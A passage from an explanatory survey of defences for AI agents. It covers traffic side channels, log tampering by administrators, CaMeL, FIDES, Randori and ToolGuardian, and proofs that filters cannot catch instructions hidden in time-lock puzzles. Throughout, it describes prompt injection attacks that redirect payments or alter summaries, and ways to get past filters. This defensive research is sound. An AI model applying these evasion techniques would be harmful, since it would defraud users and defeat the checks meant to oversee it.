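where $C$ is a small constant. Many services stream a reply, which means that they send each token as soon as the model produces it. A service that streamed "Your plumber is paid" one word at a time would send messages of 4, 7, 2 and 4 characters, plus the constant. Many other sentences have the same pattern, but over a long reply the sizes, and the pauses between messages, can be distinctive enough for a classifier to recognise the topic.

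The reconciliation check can't detect this. The eavesdropper changes nothing and sends nothing to the runtime, so $D$ and $S$ stay equal and the content gates have no text to inspect.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested the attack on 28 models. They assumed an eavesdropper who can record encrypted traffic but not decrypt it, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back a fifth of the versions for testing.

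Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent if the classifier ranks every target conversation above every non-target conversation. The best classifier reached at least 98 per cent on 13 of the 28 models, according to the paper's per-model results (its text gives 17). The lowest score was 71 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Google's three models scored between 82 and 84 per cent, perhaps because Google sends many tokens at a time.

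These scores come from a test in which target conversations were common. An eavesdropper would have to find a few targets among many other conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the classifier's precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 models, they estimated it could find 5 to 20 per cent of the targets with no false alarms.

That estimate is less certain than it sounds. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, where a single false alarm is a rate of more than four in 10,000. One false alarm would produce the drop in precision seen for several models, from 100 per cent to 10.5 per cent, when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the targets. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the Wilson formula allows a true rate of up to 16 in 10,000. If the classifier finds a fifth of the targets,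 nearly all the conversations it flags could then be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting these projections conservatively.

The classifiers improved as the researchers collected more data, and the test used only single questions. An eavesdropper who watched one person for weeks could combine evidence from many conversations.

### Fixes and related attacks

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act or did not respond. The results for the 28 models predate these fixes.

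The researchers tested three remedies, and the table shows how each changed the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect.

| Remedy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted the first of these defenses. The remaining scores look high, but the researchers think that random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. Fake messages let the reply arrive at full speed, but they double or triple the traffic.

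Other studies have identified the agent or model behind encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a November paper on finding unauthorised agents in companies, cites AgentPrint, a system that identifies which agent produced a recording. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866. The paper also cites a benchmark in which a classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that counts each model equally. To do this, an observer needs a recording point on the network and a classifier trained for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer.

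Agents may leak more information than chatbots because they produce traffic when they plan, call tools and return to the model. According to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), AgentPrint can also infer users' personal attributes from their habits over time. A virtual private network (VPN) is not a complete remedy because, as *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes, traffic through it can still reveal which websites a person visits.

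A stranger who emails the assistant sees none of this traffic. The stranger can only time the assistant's replies, and a slow reply may only mean that the server was busy. McDonald and Bar Or describe an intermediate case from earlier research, in which the attacker is another customer of the same model provider. Some providers reuse stored results for similar prompts, so the attacker can send a guess, measure how quickly the reply arrives, and infer whether someone else has sent something similar. The attacker needs an account with the provider but no access to the network.

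None of the outside controls that Metere names addresses message sizes. Validated encryption software, like other encryption software, preserves the length of a message. Padding every message to the same size and sending at a fixed rate gives strong protection, but it uses more bandwidth and slows the reply. Running the model on the organisation's own machines keeps prompts and replies off the public internet, and the threat model in *enclawed* requires this for its high-security setting.

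### A harmful action with a correct log

A dishonest operator can do harm without an injection. Suppose an administrator replaces the plumber's account number with a friend's in the assistant's list of approved payees. The assistant requests the payment, the gate finds the account on the list, the bank pays, and the log records the friend's account. $D$ and $S$ each contain one payment to that account, so they match.

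Metere's experiments include no such operator. A designer would learn little from measuring a detection rate, because the check can't catch any case in which the log is correct. Someone would have to compare the payment with a copy of the plumber's invoice that the administrator can't change, though the plumber might notice the missing payment first.

Metere's outside control is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. For example, one administrator could maintain the list of payees while another person approves each new account number. *enclawed* has a queue where a person can allow or deny selected actions before they happen, and an organisation could give that job to someone who has no access to the list. This stops one dishonest administrator if the second person checks the account number against the invoice, but not if the two cooperate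 or the second person approves everything.

The outside witness in the commercial version of Metere's software makes the action harder to deny. If the witness is unavailable at startup, the runtime loads no add-ons for the rest of the run, which Metere confirmed by disabling the witness and repeating the test. The witness's signed record would prove that the gate approved the friend's account, but the witness does not check whether anyone owed the friend money.

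### When the end of the log is missing

The administrator could also try to remove the evidence. If the log has 500 entries and the administrator deletes the last 12, including the payment, the remaining 488 still form a valid hash chain, so the chain alone can't reveal the deletion. Metere advises organisations to send the log to write-once storage or to a separate machine that collects logs.

The bank's records would still reveal that the log is missing a payment, unless the administrator could also alter the runtime's copy of them. Keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere helps, but it protects only entries made before the copy. If the runtime sends a copy every hour on the hour, an administrator can make the payment at 14:05 and delete its entry at 14:40, and the log at 15:00 will still be consistent with the hash from 14:00. Sending each entry as soon as the runtime writes it leaves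 the administrator much less time to delete it undetected.

A witness can also expose the missing entries if it keeps its own records. Metere's test program stores the witness's signed records in the same folder as the audit log. That is reasonable for a test, but in everyday use an administrator with access to the folder could cut the end off both files.

| Control | Payment to the friend, correctly logged | Deletion of the last log entries |
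|---|---|---|
| Separation of duty | Needs a second person's approval | Needs someone with access to the log |
| Outside witness | Goes ahead, but leaves a signed record | Detectable if the witness keeps its own copy |
| Write-once storage | Goes ahead, but leaves a permanent record | Impossible for entries that have already arrived |

Only separation of duty can prevent the payment. The other two controls preserve evidence for an investigator, who still needs a reason to look.

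### Which attacks need more than control of the inputs?

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Is control of the inputs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a web page before the agent clicks | Control of a page that the agent visits | Yes |
| Replace a shared file after approval | Permission to edit that file | Yes, if the attacker supplied the file |
| Change an approved OpenClaw script | Access to the user's machine | Not by itself |
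| Redirect a click on the desktop | Code running in the user's session | No |
| Make an unlogged change and undo it | A way around the gate | Not by itself |
| Infer a topic from encrypted traffic | A position on the network | No |
| Infer other customers' prompts from reply times | An account with the same model provider | No |
| Redirect a payment and log it correctly | An administrator's privileges | No |

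NVD describes attackers who exploit the OpenClaw script flaw as remote, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) rates the same flaw as needing local access, low privileges and an action by the user. A remote attacker might not need local access if the agent has a tool for editing files, because an injection might make the agent change the script.

Eavesdropping and collusion need powers that the email assistant's attacker lacks, so it is reasonable to leave them to other controls. But some races need only the powers this attacker already has. The attacker can't change an email after it arrives, but can put a file in a shared folder and keep editing it while the assistant works. A runtime could therefore detect every attack in Metere's tests and still send or act on a file that the attacker changed after the gate approved it.

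## Can a runtime guarantee more than a measured detection rate?

The gates and checks in Metere's runtime stop only the attacks they detect, such as from a suspicious phrase or a payment with no log entry. A designer can instead build the runtime so that an email can't cause certain actions, whatever it contains and whatever the model outputs. If the payment tool can only send money to accounts that the user has saved, and the assistant can't change that list, no email can make it pay any other account, even if the runtime doesn't detect the attack.

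Let $A(x)$ be the set of actions the assistant takes when an email contains the text $x$, and let $P$ be the set of actions permitted for the user's request. The guarantee is then

$$A(x)\subseteq P\quad\text{for every possible text } x.$$

A detection rate describes the emails in a test. This statement also covers emails that nobody has thought of, because it follows from how the runtime's code works. But its usefulness depends on the choice of $P$. If $P$ allows any payment to the plumber, an email can raise a payment from 240 euros to 2,400 without violating the guarantee.

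### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the assistant's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to use, but never reads outside text such as emails or documents. A quarantined model reads that text but has no access to tools.

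Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that two models are not enough by themselves. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the privileged model planned, but sends the document to the attacker.

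CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of Python. The program determines which tools can run and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
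4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

### The plumber's bill under CaMeL

For the plumber's bill, the privileged model would write a program that searches the mailbox for the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and does the same for the quote. If the amounts match, the program pays the bill and messages the flatmate.

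An injected email instruction to send a private document to an outsider now fails because the program has no step that sends one. The instruction may still influence the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong amount or account number.

A wrong account number from a false invoice is still dangerous, but its label marks it as untrusted because it came from an email. If the payment policy requires an account number that the user typed or saved, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user to approve it.

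The policy also blocks the plumber's real account number, because that number came from an email too and the policy doesn't distinguish it from a fake one. The user could approve the payment after checking the number, or save the plumber as a payee so that the program can take the number from a trusted list. The amount would still come from the email, so the policy would need a rule for that as well.

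### What the policy checks cost

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL performs comparably to other agents while stopping nearly all attacks. Other tests have found a greater loss of performance, including one by Chang and colleagues in which CaMeL completed 27.5 per cent of tasks.

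In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which also plans before reading outside text and tracks labels. They tried nine attacks on each of the 16 tasks and repeated every run three times.

| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
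|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori with policy checks, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Many of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish, so its totals are below 432. The completion rates are also uncertain because they come from only 16 different tasks. For CaMeL, the uncertainty is more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

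Much of the protection comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a sensible plan for the task would never contain. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan has no payment step to exploit. Still, two such attacks succeeded against CaMeL when it ran without policy checks. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that selected tools based on the file's text.

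The policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half and stopped only the last 1 per cent or so of attacks. This result understates the value of the checks, because AgentDojo's attacks were not written to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would target a value that the plan already uses, such as the plumber's account number, and only the policy protects such values.

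The downside also depends on the kind of task. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and their extension of it on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks.

| Tasks | Total | CaMeL completed | CaMeLoT completed | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 28 | 24 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Slack messages | 21 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
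| All | 97 | 49 | 51 | 17 |

Both systems blocked 17 ordinary tasks, so each had a false-positive rate of at least 18 per cent. Another 22 tasks failed under both because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably complete some of them. Better planning would help with most of the 17 only if the new plans avoided using untrusted data where the policy forbids it.

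### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call when the program reaches it, so the program may have completed several steps before CaMeL blocks one. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better plan.

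This allows rules about order. The reconciliation check can't detect that the assistant told the flatmate the bill was settled before paying it. In CaMeLoT, a designer could write

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{message flatmate}\Rightarrow\text{payment already requested}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". The rule would reject a plan with the steps in the wrong order. It would not show that the bank had made the payment, because the model checker sees only the program.

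Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers expected this because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools at the planning stage. Most of the others depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can currently read a file.

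Data that an agent saves needs protection too, because an injection saved today could influence next week's plan. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels attached to saved data between requests and never shows the data itself to the planning model.

### Letting some untrusted data through

Randori completed more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on, partly because its plan can endorse a value, declaring in advance that the program may use it despite its untrusted source. If the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the plan could endorse the account number in the email. The model writes the endorsements before the agent has read anything untrusted, so an attacker can't add one through an email but can exploit one that is already there.

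Both successful attacks on Randori did this. The user had asked it to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement turned off, Randori blocked the attack but completed 26 of 48 tasks with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31. CaMeL completed 18 with its checks on, so endorsement explains only part of Randori's lead.

Garby and colleagues regard such attacks as a limit of any defence based on where data comes from, and CaMeL's threat model excludes them. The plumber's bill is a similar case. If the user allows an email to determine where the money goes, the label can't show whether the email is fraudulent. The assistant needs other evidence, such as an account number from an earlier bill.

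Randori's labels have a stronger foundation than CaMeL's. Garby and colleagues wrote the program that runs Randori in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that secret data can't influence public outputs. In the example of the flat's lowest price, this means the assistant's message would be the same whatever that price was. The proof covers every agent written in the Randori language, including agents that generate and run new code. It assumes that developers label data correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

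### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of requiring a complete plan. FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model and gives it only their names. The model can pass a named result to another tool or query a quarantined model about it.

If the main model's next step depends on what an email contains, FIDES can restrict what the model receives to a yes or no answer. A single yes or no can't carry an injection, though it can still be false. The main model can also open the email, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies block important actions such as payments.

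Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The basic agent in the table has labels but hides nothing from the model.

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
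| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With policy checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher on average than the basic agent's, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger reasoning model. An unprotected agent still completed far more tasks than FIDES.

The zeros depend partly on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues examined such cases across all the systems. They removed blocked calls that AgentDojo had scored as successes, but they also removed actions that the policies allowed and attacks that only changed text. A zero calculated this way shows that the policies worked as written, but a user might still object to some of what they allow.

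Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the tool's data counts as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If that tool were the email assistant's mailbox search, an email from a stranger would count as trusted, just like a request from the user. Microsoft is considering the opposite default.

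### What these guarantees assume and leave out

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is benign. If a user pastes in a malicious request from a website, believing it will tidy their finances, the privileged model will plan the actions it describes, and CaMeL will treat any account number in it as trusted. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious links, phrases meant to override instructions, and unusual text. Such a screen has to recognise attacks, so its protection is again limited by its detection rate.

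The guarantee also depends on someone writing correct policies for every tool and keeping them up to date. CaMeL's developers cite this as one reason prompt injection is not fully solved. Another is that users who see too many approval requests may start to approve everything. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, because he has struggled with similar ones despite two decades in application security.

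Tallam and Miller suggest writing the rules in a policy language so that tools can share them and auditors can test them. To reduce approval requests, they would sort actions into three tiers. Reading open data would need only a basic check, a change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if it used untrusted data, and a payment or an outgoing email would need full checks and approval by more than one method. They expect the tiers to raise CaMeL's completion rate, based on results for other access-control systems, but do not test them on CaMeL.

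The tiers would probably help most with harmless tasks that the current policies block. They would help little with the plumber's bill, because a payment belongs in the strictest tier. The user would still have to approve it, and a tired user could approve a payment to the wrong account.

Side channels may also leak private data, even if every label is correct. An outsider who can see how many times the assistant repeats an action, whether it hits an error, or how long it takes may be able to infer something about the data. Tallam and Miller recommend limiting loops that depend on secrets, handling errors and successes alike, and making sensitive steps take a fixed time. FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover timing, message sizes, or what an observer could learn from the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such leaks would rule out most outgoing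 actions once the agent had read anything private.

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL can label a value as public even when private data determined whether the program ran a step that would have changed it. CaMeL can also leak data when it retries a failed program, because the retry code runs outside the interpreter and its data has no labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more of it. These findings support Tallam and Miller's earlier call for a machine-checked proof of CaMeL. Garby and colleagues' proof is for their own system, and it still allows a small leak because whether a program finishes can depend on private data.

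An attack can also succeed without any tool call, by changing what the user reads. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the week's email, and an injected message makes the quarantined model report that the plumber has changed banks. The assistant only shows the summary, so no policy applies. If the user then types in the new account number and asks the assistant to pay it, the runtime treats the number as trusted.

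Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious links, instructions and contradictions before the user sees it. The false sentence about the plumber's bank contains no link or command, so this scan could easily miss it. Showing the source of each statement might help more, since the user could see that the news came from an unfamiliar address.

### ToolGuardian and rules for tools

The labels in CaMeL and FIDES give little protection against a payment tool that pays the plumber but secretly copies the user's bank details. ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, is meant to defend against malicious tools like this one. It examines a tool before an agent may use it, then checks each use against the user's task.

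ToolGuardian examines a tool using up to four sources of evidence: the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a test environment, and its source code. It turns the evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool reads files" or "this tool contacts an address that its description omits". A logic program then applies written rules to these facts to reach a decision. The same facts always give the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule produced it.

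Ravindran and Deochake tried this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants. With the first three sources, the rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. With the source code added, they rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. They allowed the other six harmless tools only with restrictions, because legitimate tools often have powerful functions too.

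The checks during use combine facts about several tools. A rule can allow a database search or an update to an outside service on its own, but block the update if it follows the search. A similar rule could stop the email assistant from sending a message to an outsider after searching private documents, unless the user's task called for that message.

These rules produced the right decision in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together, so they treat the result as a check that the program follows its specification. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations from a version written as ordinary code. That version allowed four of the harmful sequences but still judged every single-step case correctly.

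ToolGuardian's rules are exact, but the facts they rely on may be wrong. A tool may behave well when examined and steal data only when it receives a particular input, and the source code that would reveal this may not be available. Ravindran and Deochake therefore don't claim that ToolGuardian finds every malicious function. They also exclude side channels and attacks on the operating system, the model or ToolGuardian itself.

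### Could a filter be perfect?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter can stop every attack and still let ordinary text through.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles. A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing that can't be sped up by splitting it across machines. Suppose the email gate has one second to inspect a message and the model has a minute to work on it. If an instruction is locked in a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve, the model can read it and the gate can't. The gate also can't detect the puzzle, because the message looks ordinary.

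The proof needs several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its internal workings.
- Innocent messages vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.
- The model solves the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result also holds for slower filters and needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. Another of their proofs shows that, under a suitable definition of harm, a filter on the model's output can be unable to tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more computing time than the model.

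The result doesn't rule out useful filters, mainly because of the last assumption in the list. It shows that some model defeats every fast filter, but leaves open how filters perform with the models people use. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but warn that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Even with their model, a filter could stop any attack that isn't hidden in a puzzle.

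Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe is too strong for an agent whose harmful actions are easy to define. Their proofs concern filters that must judge whether a text is harmful, while CaMeL's payment policy only checks where an account number came from. If the quarantined model solved a puzzle in the plumber's email and returned a stranger's account number, the number would still have the email's label, and the policy would block the payment unless the user approved it.
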